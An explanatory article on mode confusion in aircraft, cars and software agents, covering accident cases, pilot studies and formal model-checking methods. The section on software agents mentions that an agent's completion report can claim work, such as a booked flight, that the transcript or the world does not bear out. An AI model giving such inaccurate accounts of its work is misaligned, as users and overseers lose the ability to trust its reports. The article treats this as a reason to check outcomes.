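# Mode confusion over which subfunctions an automated system is handling

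## Subfunctions and modes in aircraft, cars and software agents

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which parts of a task an automated system is handling. It can arise wherever a person and a machine share a job, and it matters most where the split between them can change during the job. Most of the research concerns airliner cockpits. Cars that help with steering and speed divide the work in a similar way, and so do software agents, the programs that now edit code, run tests and draft email for a user.

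On 3 August 2016 an Emirates Boeing 777 came in to land at Dubai. The commander was steering by hand while an automatic system, the autothrottle, set the engine power. The aircraft floated too far along the runway, so he decided to break off the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre that pilots call a go-around. He pushed a switch on the thrust levers that, in the air, makes the autothrottle move them forward to climb power. But the wheels had already touched the runway, and on the ground the switch by design has no effect on the autothrottle, according to *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the official report by the United Arab Emirates' Air Accident Investigation Sector. The levers stayed at idle, and the aircraft rose to 85 feet on the speed it had left and then sank. The commander pushed the levers forward by hand three seconds before the aircraft struck the runway, too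 late for the engines to respond. All 300 people on board survived, but a firefighter died when a fuel tank exploded.

The pilots told the investigators that they had not noticed the touchdown, which lasted six seconds. They thought they were still flying and that the autothrottle was therefore controlling the thrust. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the official list of causes, which includes the crew being unaware that the autothrottle had not responded. The list also includes the crew's failure to scan their instruments and check the engine thrust. The false belief was therefore not enough on its own to cause the crash, since a glance at the thrust levers would have corrected it. The commander's training had given him little reason to look. He had flown 54 go-arounds in the simulator, and in the normal ones he started the climb from above 50 feet, where the switch works.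 He had practised go-arounds after touchdown only with the autothrottle off.

The error is mistakenly believing that the machine is doing, or has done, part of the job. Often nobody then does that part. People also make the opposite mistake, taking on a part that the machine is still performing, so that the two work against each other.

A subfunction is one separable part of a task that a person or a machine can perform, such as holding speed or running tests. A mode is a setting or state of a system that determines which subfunctions it performs and how it responds to input. The Dubai autothrottle was on throughout the approach, but it used two modes. In SPEED mode, it moved the levers to hold the speed the pilots had chosen. At 25 feet, it switched automatically to IDLE mode and drew the levers back for the landing. Pilots therefore could not predict what the autothrottle would do next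 just from knowing that it was on.

### A landing aircraft: thrust, pitch and roll

Throughout an approach, the pilots or the automation must control thrust (the forward push of the engines), pitch (the tilt of the nose up or down) and roll (the tilt of the wings, which turns the aircraft).

An autopilot controls pitch and roll. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the two-axis autopilot in most light aircraft does this. If the pilot sets a heading of 270 degrees to fly due west, the system reads the present heading and bank angle, works out which way to turn and how steeply to bank (usually 30 degrees at most), and sends commands to small motors that move the control surfaces. On many airliners, a separate system, the autothrottle, controls the engines. The Boeing 777's autothrottle moves the same thrust levers that the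 pilots hold, and it aims for either a chosen speed or a chosen amount of thrust, depending on its mode.

Many cockpits also have a flight director, which calculates the pitch and roll needed to follow the chosen path and shows them as bars on the pilot's display. The pilot can follow the bars by hand or let the autopilot follow them. The bars look much the same either way, and the FAA handbook lists as a common error that pilots sometimes lose track of whether the autopilot is following them. The same chapter warns that a pilot who presses on the controls to "help" an engaged autopilot can lead it to adjust the aircraft against that pressure, which in more than a few cases ended in a crash.

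Pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on and off separately. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), a circular of advice to airlines, treats them as distinct systems and encourages crews to practise with different combinations, such as the autothrottle on and the other two off. At Dubai the commander disconnected the autopilot at 930 feet and left the autothrottle on, in line with his airline's policy.

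The division is harder to follow because the subfunctions affect one another. Raising the nose slows an aircraft and lowering it speeds the aircraft up, so an automated system can hold speed through either the engines or the pitch, depending on the mode. The job of holding speed can therefore pass from the autothrottle to the autopilot, or stop being done, while every switch stays where the pilot put it. Something of this kind happened to Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The flight instructor Rob Mark recounts in *An extra set of hands* that its pilot had deactivated the autothrottle without meaning to.

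Pilots learn which modes are active or armed mainly from the mode display, a strip of short labels above the flight instruments. On the 777 it shows, from left to right, the autothrottle, roll and pitch modes. The autothrottle field has five possible labels, the roll field nine and the pitch field ten. Active modes appear in green and armed modes in white. An armed mode is one that a pilot or the system has selected and that will take over once some condition is met. The levers and engine readings are a second source, since they show what the engines are doing regardless of the label. Pilots still have a duty to watch, because the 2022 circular leaves them responsible for the flight path at all times.

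### A car on a motorway: speed, steering and watching the road

Motorway driving also divides into controlling speed, staying in lane, and watching for and reacting to hazards such as a stopped lorry or a cyclist. Driver assistance systems take over some of these subfunctions. Adaptive cruise control uses radar or cameras to hold a set speed and slow down behind a car in front. Lane centring reads the lane markings and steers to stay between them. In many cars a driver can use cruise control without the steering help. Tesla's Autopilot combines two such functions under one name.

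Even when speed and steering are both automatic, the driver still has to watch the road, because the sensors miss some hazards and the steering can disengage where lane markings fade, sometimes with little warning. Watching the road has no switch and usually no indicator, so after the car has held its lane and distance for twenty minutes, the driver has very little sign that this third part of the job was never automated. Pilots at least learn in training which tasks are automated and have a colleague in the next seat, while most drivers have only a manual and the dashboard symbols.

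### A coding or office agent: editing, testing, saving, drafting and sending

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. By itself it can describe a correction to a file but cannot make one. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a file editor, a command line or an email account. In each use of a tool, or tool call, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives details such as which file to open. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to decide its next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this software the "agent harness".

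The harness can keep a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. At the end, the agent usually writes its user a completion report, often only a few lines long, on what it has done. The transcript holds each tool's actual output, but the model writes the report as new text, so the two can differ in content as well as length.

A software agent's subfunctions are the steps of its task. Someone who asks a coding agent to repair a login page may think of this as one action, but the agent has to edit the file, run the tests and save the result to the project's history. Each step takes at least one separate request, which the agent may or may not make. Anthropic's guide sketches a check for a similar job, in which the agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. The check runs the relevant tests itself and looks in the transcript for calls that read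 the code, edited it and ran tests. It does both because an agent can write working code without testing it, or run tests that its code fails.

Office work also divides into subfunctions. Drafting an email and sending it have very different consequences, so a user may allow an agent to draft but not send. Coding agents often have modes, as cockpit systems do, such as one that only lets the agent read files and propose a plan and another that lets it change the files.

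Anthropic's guide distinguishes what an agent tells its user from the state of the world when the agent stops. A travel agent program may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also mentions WebArena, a set of tasks for agents that use websites. For purchases, WebArena checks that the order is in the shop's records, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

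A pilot's or driver's indicators change as the work happens, but the user of a software agent often reads a report after the work is done. If the report is wrong, the user has to check the transcript or the files to find out.

| Domain | Subfunction | Who can perform it | Where the person can see its status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Thrust | Pilot or autothrottle | Left field of the mode display; thrust levers; engine readings |
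| Aircraft | Roll | Pilot or autopilot | Middle field of the mode display; autopilot status label |
| Aircraft | Pitch | Pilot or autopilot | Right field of the mode display; autopilot status label |
| Car | Speed | Driver or cruise control | Cruise symbol and set speed on the dashboard |
| Car | Steering | Driver or lane centring | Steering symbol on the dashboard |
| Car | Watching the road | Driver | Usually no indicator |
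| Agent | Editing | User or agent | The file itself; edit calls in the transcript |
| Agent | Testing | User or agent | Test output in the transcript |
| Agent | Saving | User or agent | The file on disk or the project's history |
| Agent | Drafting | User or agent | Drafts folder |
| Agent | Sending | User, or agent with permission | Sent folder; send call in the transcript |

### From word processors to cockpits

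The idea of mode error began with much simpler machines. In 1979 the interface designer Jef Raskin called modes a basic design failure of computers. The Raskin Center's *Modes Are Still Harmful* restates his definition of a mode as any state in which the same user action gives a different result than it would in another state. Caps Lock is an everyday example. Another is the choice in a word processor between inserting and overtyping, where the same keystroke either pushes the existing text along or overwrites it. In a mode error, the user acts sensibly on a false belief about the machine's state, and Raskin blamed the design for letting that belief persist.

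Mode confusion occurs in aircraft cockpits. Victor Riley, a human-factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, compares it to a universal remote control turning off the television because it was not set to the DVD player. His aviation example is an Airbus A320 crew who entered a figure for their descent, believing it was an angle. The unit was set to vertical speed, so the aircraft descended far more steeply than they intended, resulting in a fatal crash.

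Unlike most word processors, automated systems can change mode without the operator's input. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that this turns the operator into a supervisor who must keep track of which mode the automation is in and what it is doing, on top of the original job. Pilots are not always taught enough to do this. Riley cites a NASA study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner that found 289 rules for moving between its vertical modes, fewer than half of which were covered in the training material.

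Eastern Airlines Flight 401 is an early example of a mode change that the crew probably caused without noticing. In December 1972 its pilots were circling near Miami at 2,000 feet on autopilot while they worked on a faulty landing-gear light. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the aircraft's control wheel could cancel the altitude hold while the engagement lever stayed in place. The only signs would be a light going out and a missing label. Seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades, the first officer asked, "We're still at 2,000, right?" The investigators did not establish for certain why the descent began, though the flight data are consistent with a knock to the wheel.

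An automated system can also fail to enter a mode that its operator has selected. Riley suggests this may have happened on the Korean Airlines 747 that Soviet fighters shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The crew may have selected the navigation mode correctly and assumed that it had engaged, although the aircraft was never close enough to its planned track for that to happen. Alternatively, they may have failed to select it.

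Experiments provide stronger evidence than accident reconstructions. Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested airline pilots in simulators, using situations in which the automation behaves in ways pilots tend not to expect. One was a go-around in an A320 from below 100 feet, where the autothrottle disconnects and the lever position that normally selects a mode commands full thrust instead. Only one of 18 pilots flew it without exceeding the speed limit for the flaps, and he did so by turning off all the automation. Because the researchers chose situations likely to mislead pilots, the result doesn't show how often such errors occur on ordinary flights, but it shows that trained pilots can hold wrong expectations about equipment they use.

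Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, add that crews generally discover such mistakes when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time left. This fits the Dubai record, in which the mode display continued to show IDLE until about four seconds before the impact, and neither pilot could later recall any change on it.

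## What counts as mode confusion, and what does not

Researchers use the terms mode error, mode awareness, automation surprise and mode confusion to describe mix-ups like these. They agree on what a mode error is, differ somewhat over mode awareness and automation surprise, and mostly leave mode confusion undefined.

### How researchers use the terms

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of papers for NASA, point out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

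The psychologist Donald Norman classed mode errors as slips, in which a person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe them as a mixture of a slip and a misjudged situation. The operator usually does carry out the intended action, but it has the wrong effect because the machine is not in the state the operator supposes. This affects the remedy, because spacing the buttons further apart does not help an operator who pressed the intended one.

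Mode errors with a word processor are always things the user did, but with an autopilot, things can also go wrong because the pilot fails to act, so Woods and colleagues add errors of omission. In the Dubai go-around, pushing the switch on the ground was a mode error, because the same push would have worked in the air. Leaving the levers at idle afterwards was an omission caused by the same false belief. It is simpler to use "mode error" only for actions and another term for the belief.

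Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what automated systems do. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, define it as the operator's knowledge and understanding of how the system is behaving and will behave in a given mode. The definitions differ because a pilot can have the ability and still be wrong at a particular moment. Sarter and Woods doubt that a consensus definition would help. They call the broader term, situation awareness, "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities" and would rather study the activities, such as how pilots direct their attention. But to decide whether a particular person was mistaken at a particular time, it is better to define mode awareness as knowing the current mode and what the system will do next in it, because an investigator can compare what the person took the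 mode to be with what the flight recorder shows.

Woods and Sarter define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Andre and Degani report that the phrase is also used more loosely, for the errors and other problems that follow from lost mode awareness, and they call it ill-defined. Treating a surprise as an event is clearer. In a survey by Sarter and Woods, four reports concerned descent manoeuvres that the flight computer flew with surprising abruptness, and a pilot can be startled in this way while knowing exactly which mode is active. A crew can also be wrong about the mode for a whole approach without finding out, if the mode makes no difference on that approach.

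Andre and Degani use the term "mode confusion" in discussing a mishap with a car's cruise control, but they don't define it. Sarter and Woods mostly write of a lack of mode awareness instead. If mode confusion is a wrong belief about which subfunctions the system is performing or has performed, it is narrower than a lack of mode awareness. A pilot who has no idea what the autothrottle is doing, or who cannot say what it will do next, lacks mode awareness but may not believe anything false about the present. Because mode confusion is a belief, it can last for an hour before it leads to a mode error or a surprise.

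### What airline pilots knew about their flight computer

Sarter and Woods's 1993 collection reports three studies of pilots and the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. This computer can fly a whole route once the pilots type it in on a keyboard. The pilots choose the system's modes with buttons and knobs on a separate panel, where they can also override the typed route by dialling in a speed, heading or altitude. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude.

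The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Two thirds of these agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots new to cockpits of this kind, 54 per cent agreed with the second statement, against 11 per cent of those who had flown one before. The percentages are a poor guide to the airline as a whole, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to do so. The incidents the pilots described are more useful. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often the aircraft had been holding a chosen rate of climb or descent, its speed had drifted out of range, and the system had switched itself to a mode that protects the speed, sometimes with a sharp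 change in the rate. Other pilots had typed in a descent but forgotten to dial a lower altitude on the panel. The panel setting overrides the typed one, so the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started down, and slowed.

Sarter then watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions of their training for the aircraft. They learned the routine procedures quickly but still had trouble in the later sessions with how the modes interact. Some could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but could not work out what it would do in an abandoned one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not apply when needed.

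In the third study, 20 volunteer airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator. The researchers had built the trip around difficulties that had come up in the survey and the training sessions. Fourteen of the pilots already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor acted as second pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer recorded each pilot's actions and introduced failures. The researchers also asked questions during the quiet parts of the flight.

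Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. The harder items went much worse:

| What the pilot had to do | Fully correct, of 20 | What the others did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 | 13 did not understand what the autothrottle would do; 3 knew but did not think of it until asked |
| Name the two main mode labels that appear during the take-off run | 5 | 12 named one, 3 named neither |
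| Say when go-around mode becomes available during a landing | 5 | 8 knew it depended on altitude but not which; 4 had no idea; 3 gave the wrong trigger |
| Give the three ways to leave approach mode once it is following the runway's radio signals | 3 | 7 knew none; 3 knew two; 7 gave at least one that works and one that does not |
| Say how the system holds speed in its two kinds of computed descent | 9 for one kind, 8 for the other | The rest could not |

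The take-off item is the closest to the Dubai accident. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they described the procedure. A pilot who followed that description would believe thrust was under manual control while the autothrottle was still setting it.

Most of the table, though, records what pilots said about how the modes work, not what they believed about the aircraft they were flying. A pilot can misunderstand a mode for years without being confused on any flight, because the situation in which it would matter never comes up. Sarter and Woods suggest this is common, since pilots can stay with a few modes they know well. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

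The pilots' behavior in the simulator is better evidence of confusion. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at some point entered a new target and then failed to switch on a mode that would fly to it. This happened 11 times in all. According to the researchers, these pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not respond, and had treated the computer like a colleague who only needs to be told the new altitude. The gap between the groups suggests that experience helps, although six trainees are too few to measure how much.

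### Slips, overconfidence and not looking

A slip can lead to mode confusion, as it did for the pilots who forgot to switch on a mode. Leaving out the button press was a lapse, and Sarter and Woods point out that the buttons for the typed route are easy to forget because they are on a different panel from the keyboard. The pilots' resulting belief that the system was flying to the new target was mode confusion. A pilot who turns the speed knob when they mean to change the heading has also made a slip, but they are not confused about the modes if they could still say correctly which ones were active. However, a slip that switches something off unnoticed, like the push on the control wheel that may have cancelled the altitude hold on Eastern Flight 401, leaves the crew believing that it is still on.

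Overestimating how well a function works is a different mistake from mode confusion. For example, a driver may know that lane centring is steering the car but wrongly expect it to manage a tight bend. Surveys of what drivers think assistance systems can do may pick up either mistake, depending on the question. The two are hard to distinguish when a function handles only part of a job, but one workable test is whether the system attempts the job at all in its current mode. Plain cruise control only holds a set speed, so a driver who expects it to brake for the car in front is confused about what it covers. A driver who expects adaptive cruise control to do so is right about what it covers, even if the sensors sometimes miss a car. A dashboard light showing which functions are active might correct the first driver but would give the second no new information.

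Failing to check the mode display, as the Dubai crew did, is different from being wrong about the mode. A pilot may be right without checking, or wrong while looking straight at the display. In the simulator study, the researchers cut off the radio signal that marks the descent path to the runway. The path indicator and the flight director bars vanished, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, by the observer's estimate, even though they were looking directly at the display at that stage of the flight. Sarter and Woods conclude that making something disappear is a poor way to announce a fault.

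Mode confusion can also cause someone not to check the mode display. An aircraft's behaviour changes slowly for much of a flight, so pilots look at the display when they expect a change instead of watching it constantly. If they are wrong about what the system is about to do, they will look at the wrong moments and miss the information that would show their mistake.

### Strasbourg and Bangalore

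On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. Woods and colleagues think a mode error may have been part of the cause. The pilot appears to have entered 33 for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the system was in another descent mode, in which 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. The two kinds of figure looked almost the same in the display window, and the pilots had to check a label to tell them apart. An airliner approaching at 145 knots on a 3.3-degree slope loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended roughly four times as steeply as the crew intended. Riley describes an A320 descending on the wrong setting, and although he gives no place or date, his example fits this accident.

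If this reconstruction is right, Strasbourg was probably a mode error that did not involve confusion about a subfunction. The crew were wrong about the mode, but they correctly believed that the automation was controlling the descent. It is better to count two parts of a job as separate subfunctions only if one could go undone, or pass to somebody else, while the other carried on. By that test, holding an angle and holding a rate are two ways of specifying one subfunction, the descent. If they were separate subfunctions, holding 150 knots and holding 160 would be too, and every wrong setting would count as mode confusion. A crew who asked themselves "Who is handling the descent?" would have given the right answer and still hit the mountain, because they needed to ask what the number meant.

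By contrast, the crash of another A320 at Bangalore in 1990 involved mode confusion in the full sense because, as far as the accounts show, the crew thought the automation was handling a part of the job that had gone undone. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had entered before, selecting a lower altitude also changed the mode to OPEN DESCENT. He may not have known that the aircraft was so close. On an approach, the autothrottle should hold the speed with engine power while pitch keeps the aircraft on its slope to the runway. In OPEN DESCENT, the engines went to idle and pitch was used to hold the speed, so nothing kept the aircraft on the slope. The flight director bars now directed the pilot to fly below it. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Sarter and Woods give at least three ways into the mode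 and Woods and colleagues at least five, most of which did not require the pilot to ask for it.

### Beliefs that are right by luck, and beliefs nobody formed

A driver in a borrowed car might assume that the cruise control is on because it always is in her own, and happen to be right. She is not confused, because her belief is true, but she does not know the mode either, since she would have believed the same thing with the cruise control off. If mode awareness is knowledge, she lacks it. One of the four pilots who gave the correct answer about the abandoned take-off was in a similar position. He would have disconnected the autothrottle because he took this to be standard procedure, and he did not know what would happen if he left it on. A study that scored only what pilots did would have counted him as understanding the system. Sarter and Woods acknowledge this weakness of judging awareness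 from performance, and recommend interviewing pilots afterwards to find out why they acted as they did.

People who never formed a belief about what the automation was handling are harder to classify, partly because asking them can create one. Another method of measuring awareness is to freeze the simulator and question the pilot about the situation. Sarter and Woods object that pilots can learn from the question what is important. The three pilots who remembered the autothrottle only when asked about it show how strong such a hint can be.

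Andre and Degani describe a case of this kind, which happened to Degani while he was driving on a wet night. He had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and nothing in the car indicated it. He took his exit and lifted his foot, meaning to coast down the ramp and into a bend. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control accelerated it with a jolt that made him lose control, but no other cars were at the intersection.

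The driver probably never said to himself "the cruise control is off", but his plan to coast relied on nothing else controlling the speed, so he can fairly be said to have believed it was off. At 60 miles per hour, however, he was setting the speed himself with his foot, so he was right about who was doing that job and wrong only about what would happen when he let go. He lacked mode awareness for ten miles, but he was confused about who was controlling the speed only for the moment when the car took over.

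Inaction alone does not show that a person relied on a mistaken belief about the mode. If it did, every failure to act would count as mode confusion, even when a driver had fallen asleep. A plan that depends on the belief is good evidence, and so is what the person said at the time. Surprise afterwards is weaker evidence, since people can be startled by something they had never thought about. A person who had no view about the mode, and did nothing that depended on one, was unaware of the mode but not confused about it.

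The subject here is therefore a wrong belief about which parts of the task the automation is handling, which is narrower than what the literature on mode errors covers. Degani's moment on the ramp counts, even though the machine was doing more than he thought. A drawback of this definition is that it excludes some serious accidents, probably including Strasbourg, where everybody knew that the machine was doing the job but nobody noticed that it was using the wrong kind of number.

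## A model of the error as a mismatch between machine and user

To find mode confusion before it causes an accident, an analyst needs descriptions of what the machine does and what its user thinks it does. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed writing both in the same form so that a program can search for differences between them.

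The machine and the user's understanding of it are each described as a state machine, which is a list of states and rules that give the next state for each event, such as a button press. The analyst leaves out details that don't affect the modes. For an autopilot that is about to level off, for example, the analyst only needs to record whether the aircraft is near the chosen altitude. The user's state machine is usually smaller, because people can operate a device without knowing everything about how it works.

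The analyst then defines what counts as agreement between the two models and starts them together. A program applies every possible event to both, and repeats this from each new combination of states until no new ones turn up. If a combination breaks the agreement, the program prints the events that led to it. Computer scientists call this exhaustive search model checking and also use it on hardware designs and communication protocols.

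### A car with two functions and one lamp

A hypothetical car can control its own speed and steering. It has four states: neither function on, speed control only, steering control only, and both. One button turns both functions on if both are off, and otherwise turns off whatever is on. Braking turns both off. Nudging the steering wheel turns off only the steering control. A single dashboard lamp is lit when at least one function is on.

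The driver's model has only two states, and she uses the lamp to tell which one applies. In "on", she believes the car is handling both speed and steering, and in "off", she believes she is handling both. Her model agrees with the machine's if both functions are on and she believes "on", or if neither is on and she believes "off".

| Event | Car's actual state | Lamp | Driver's belief | Agreement |
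| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Neither | Dark | Off | Yes |
| Press the button | Both | Lit | On | Yes |
| Nudge the wheel | Speed control only | Lit | On | No |

After the nudge, the driver believes the car is steering, but it isn't. She may not find out immediately, because her hands were on the wheel when she nudged it. The car starts to drift only when she relaxes her grip.

To complete the search, the program also tries the other events. With everything off, braking or nudging changes nothing. With both functions on, or only speed control on, braking or pressing the button leads back to the start. The search reaches only three of the eight possible pairings of four car states with two beliefs. The car never reaches the state with only steering control on, because no event turns off speed control alone, so an analyst can ignore that state.

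The designers could change the lamp or the logic:

| Change | Car's state after a nudge | What the driver believes | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nudge turns off both functions | Neither | Lamp dark, so "off" | Yes |
| A nudge turns off nothing, and the car resumes steering when she lets go | Both | Lamp lit, so "on" | Yes |
| The lamp is lit only if both functions are on | Speed control only | Lamp dark, so "off" | No |
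| Each function has its own lamp, and the driver's model has a state for each combination | Speed control only | Speed control only | Yes |

The stricter lamp replaces one mistake with another. The driver now knows that she has to steer, but she thinks she is controlling the speed while the car is still holding it, much as Degani did on the motorway ramp. If she presses the button to restart the system, she turns the speed control off.

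The changes that work have drawbacks. If a nudge turns off both functions, the car may slow down whenever the driver corrects its course. If the car resumes steering by itself, it may steer back towards something she was trying to avoid. However, resuming automatically is the only one of the three changes that still works if she doesn't look at the dashboard, because both functions are on, as she believes.

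### Counting the states

The car has four states because each of its two subfunctions can be on or off. In general, n independent on/off subfunctions give 2^n states, so five give 32 and ten give 1,024.

Steps that always happen in a fixed order give far fewer states than independent steps. If a program can test a file only after editing it, and save it only after testing it, the work can be in four states: nothing done, edited, edited and tested, or all three done. A fixed sequence of n steps gives n + 1 states. If the program can skip steps, for example by saving without testing, the number rises, up to 2^n if any step can happen without the others.

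A display with k different readings can distinguish at most k states. If a car has five functions and a single lamp that is lit whenever any of them is on, 31 of the 32 combinations look the same. Similarly, if the word "done" can appear after any step in a sequence, the user cannot tell from it how many steps are complete. If it appears only after the last step, the user can tell whether the work is finished, but not which steps are missing if it isn't. A display can show the state of n independent functions with one lamp for each, but for a fixed sequence of n steps it needs only a counter that runs from 0 to n.

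Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, stated this requirement as a theorem about software that calculates pitch and roll commands for a pilot or autopilot. Under the theorem, any two system states with different modes must also have different pilot displays. They proved it for their model, so no two combinations of modes in that design produce the same display. The proof does not show that pilots will notice the difference. The theorem may also require more than users need, since they only have to tell apart the states in which they would act differently.

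### The climb that did not stop

Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. He entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. He then began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to altitude capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. The switch also disarmed the setting that had limited the climb.

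A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to raise the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of altitude capture, and because the limit was no longer armed, the aircraft would climb indefinitely. As it passed 5,000 feet he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed, but then disarmed. He levelled off at about 5,500 feet. This was mode confusion, because he had expected the autopilot to level off when it was no longer handling that task.

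Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: which of four pitch modes was active, and whether levelling off was armed. The pilot's model had one variable, which was "armed" or "not armed" and went back to "not armed" only when the aircraft reached its target altitude or the pilot cancelled the setting. The two models agreed if the pilot's was "armed" exactly when the autopilot was armed or already in altitude capture. The search program Murφ found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds.

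Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had studied it by hand and suggested keeping the setting armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby then tried this repair. The program found that if the pilot pressed the altitude-hold button on the way up, the autopilot cancelled the setting but the pilot's model did not. After Rushby corrected this, the program found that pressing the arming button a second time during altitude capture cancelled the setting but did not stop the aircraft levelling off. He made the button do nothing during altitude capture, and the program then found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have other effects. Rushby's rules were a teaching example, and he did not know whether they matched the real MD-88.

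Rushby also added a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment from "armed" to "not armed" or back. The program found many mismatches between the pilot's belief and the actual setting. He then added a light that showed whether the setting was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With this check, her beliefs were correct after each of her own actions but could still be wrong in between.

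### What counts as a disagreement

Rushby wrote his agreement condition for one autopilot. Asaf Degani and his colleagues combine the machine and the user's model into a single larger state machine and search it for certain kinds of state. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) report in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* that these were originally "illegal" and "blocking" states. In an illegal state, the machine is in one mode and the user's model is in another, as in the invented car after the nudge. In a blocking state, an event can cause a mode change that the user's model leaves out. If the driver doesn't know that a nudge can turn off the steering control, the combined machine is in a blocking state as soon as both functions are on, even before she touches the wheel. Later work by Degani and Michael Heymann also covers "augmenting" states, in which the user's model includes a change that the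 machine will not make.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give one of the few exact definitions of mode confusion. They compare what the user expects, E, with the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it, P, and consider only behaviour that matters for safety. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a trace paired with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. There is no mode confusion if both of these hold:

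traces(P) ⊆ traces(E) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(E)

In words, the machine never does anything the user's model rules out, and never refuses to do anything the model requires. In the invented car, pressing the button and then nudging the wheel is possible in both models. The car then refuses to steer, which the driver's model does not allow, so the condition on failures does not hold.

Unlike most earlier work, the definition does not require the two models to be identical. Someone who dials a number may not know whether the line will be free or busy, but neither tone will confuse them, because they expected one of the two. They would be confused if their own phone rang. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore distinguish a user who knows that she doesn't know from one who is wrong, although they accept that keeping several possibilities in mind is hard and can itself lead to mistakes.

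However, their definition covers more than a wrong belief about who is doing what. It includes the Strasbourg crash, as well as misunderstandings that have not yet had any consequences, because it compares everything the machine might do with everything the user might expect. That breadth helps an analyst find problems in a design, but an investigator also has to know what the person believed at the time.

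Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user drives with a joystick. Lankenau wrote down his own understanding of it, since he had driven it extensively. The search still found two problems that were new to the researchers. First, Lankenau believed the wheels always returned to straight ahead when the wheelchair stopped, but the user can turn them while it is standing still. In a tight space, a user who waits until the wheelchair is moving before steering makes a wider turn and may not get past an obstacle. Second, a user's senses can lag behind the machine, which the researchers thought was not serious at 6 km/h.

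### Six design features that invite confusion

Some designs make mode confusion more likely for almost any user. Leveson and her colleagues identified six such features, which Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list:

| Feature | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguous interfaces | The same two digits on an A320 could set either an angle or a rate of descent. |
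| Inconsistent behaviour | A flight computer adds thrust itself if the aircraft is too slow in a descent, but leaves the pilot to apply the speed brakes if it is too fast. |
| Indirect mode transitions | A flight computer stops a descent because the aircraft is over a speed limit, without any command from the pilot. |
| Poor feedback | The mode display stays the same while the computer interrupts that descent. |
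| Limits on operator authority | The wheelchair stops for a close obstacle even if the user is pushing the joystick forward. |
| Unintended side effects | Changing the MD-88's rate of climb also cancels the levelling off. |

The interrupted descent comes from a flight computer that Rodriguez and colleagues modelled loosely on the MD-11's. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where the speed limit begins, the computer levels it off until its speed is three knots below the limit. A message on a separate screen reports the excess speed, but nothing announces the change of mode. The researchers suggest adding alerts when the descent stops and restarts, which would make pilots more likely to notice the automatic mode changes.

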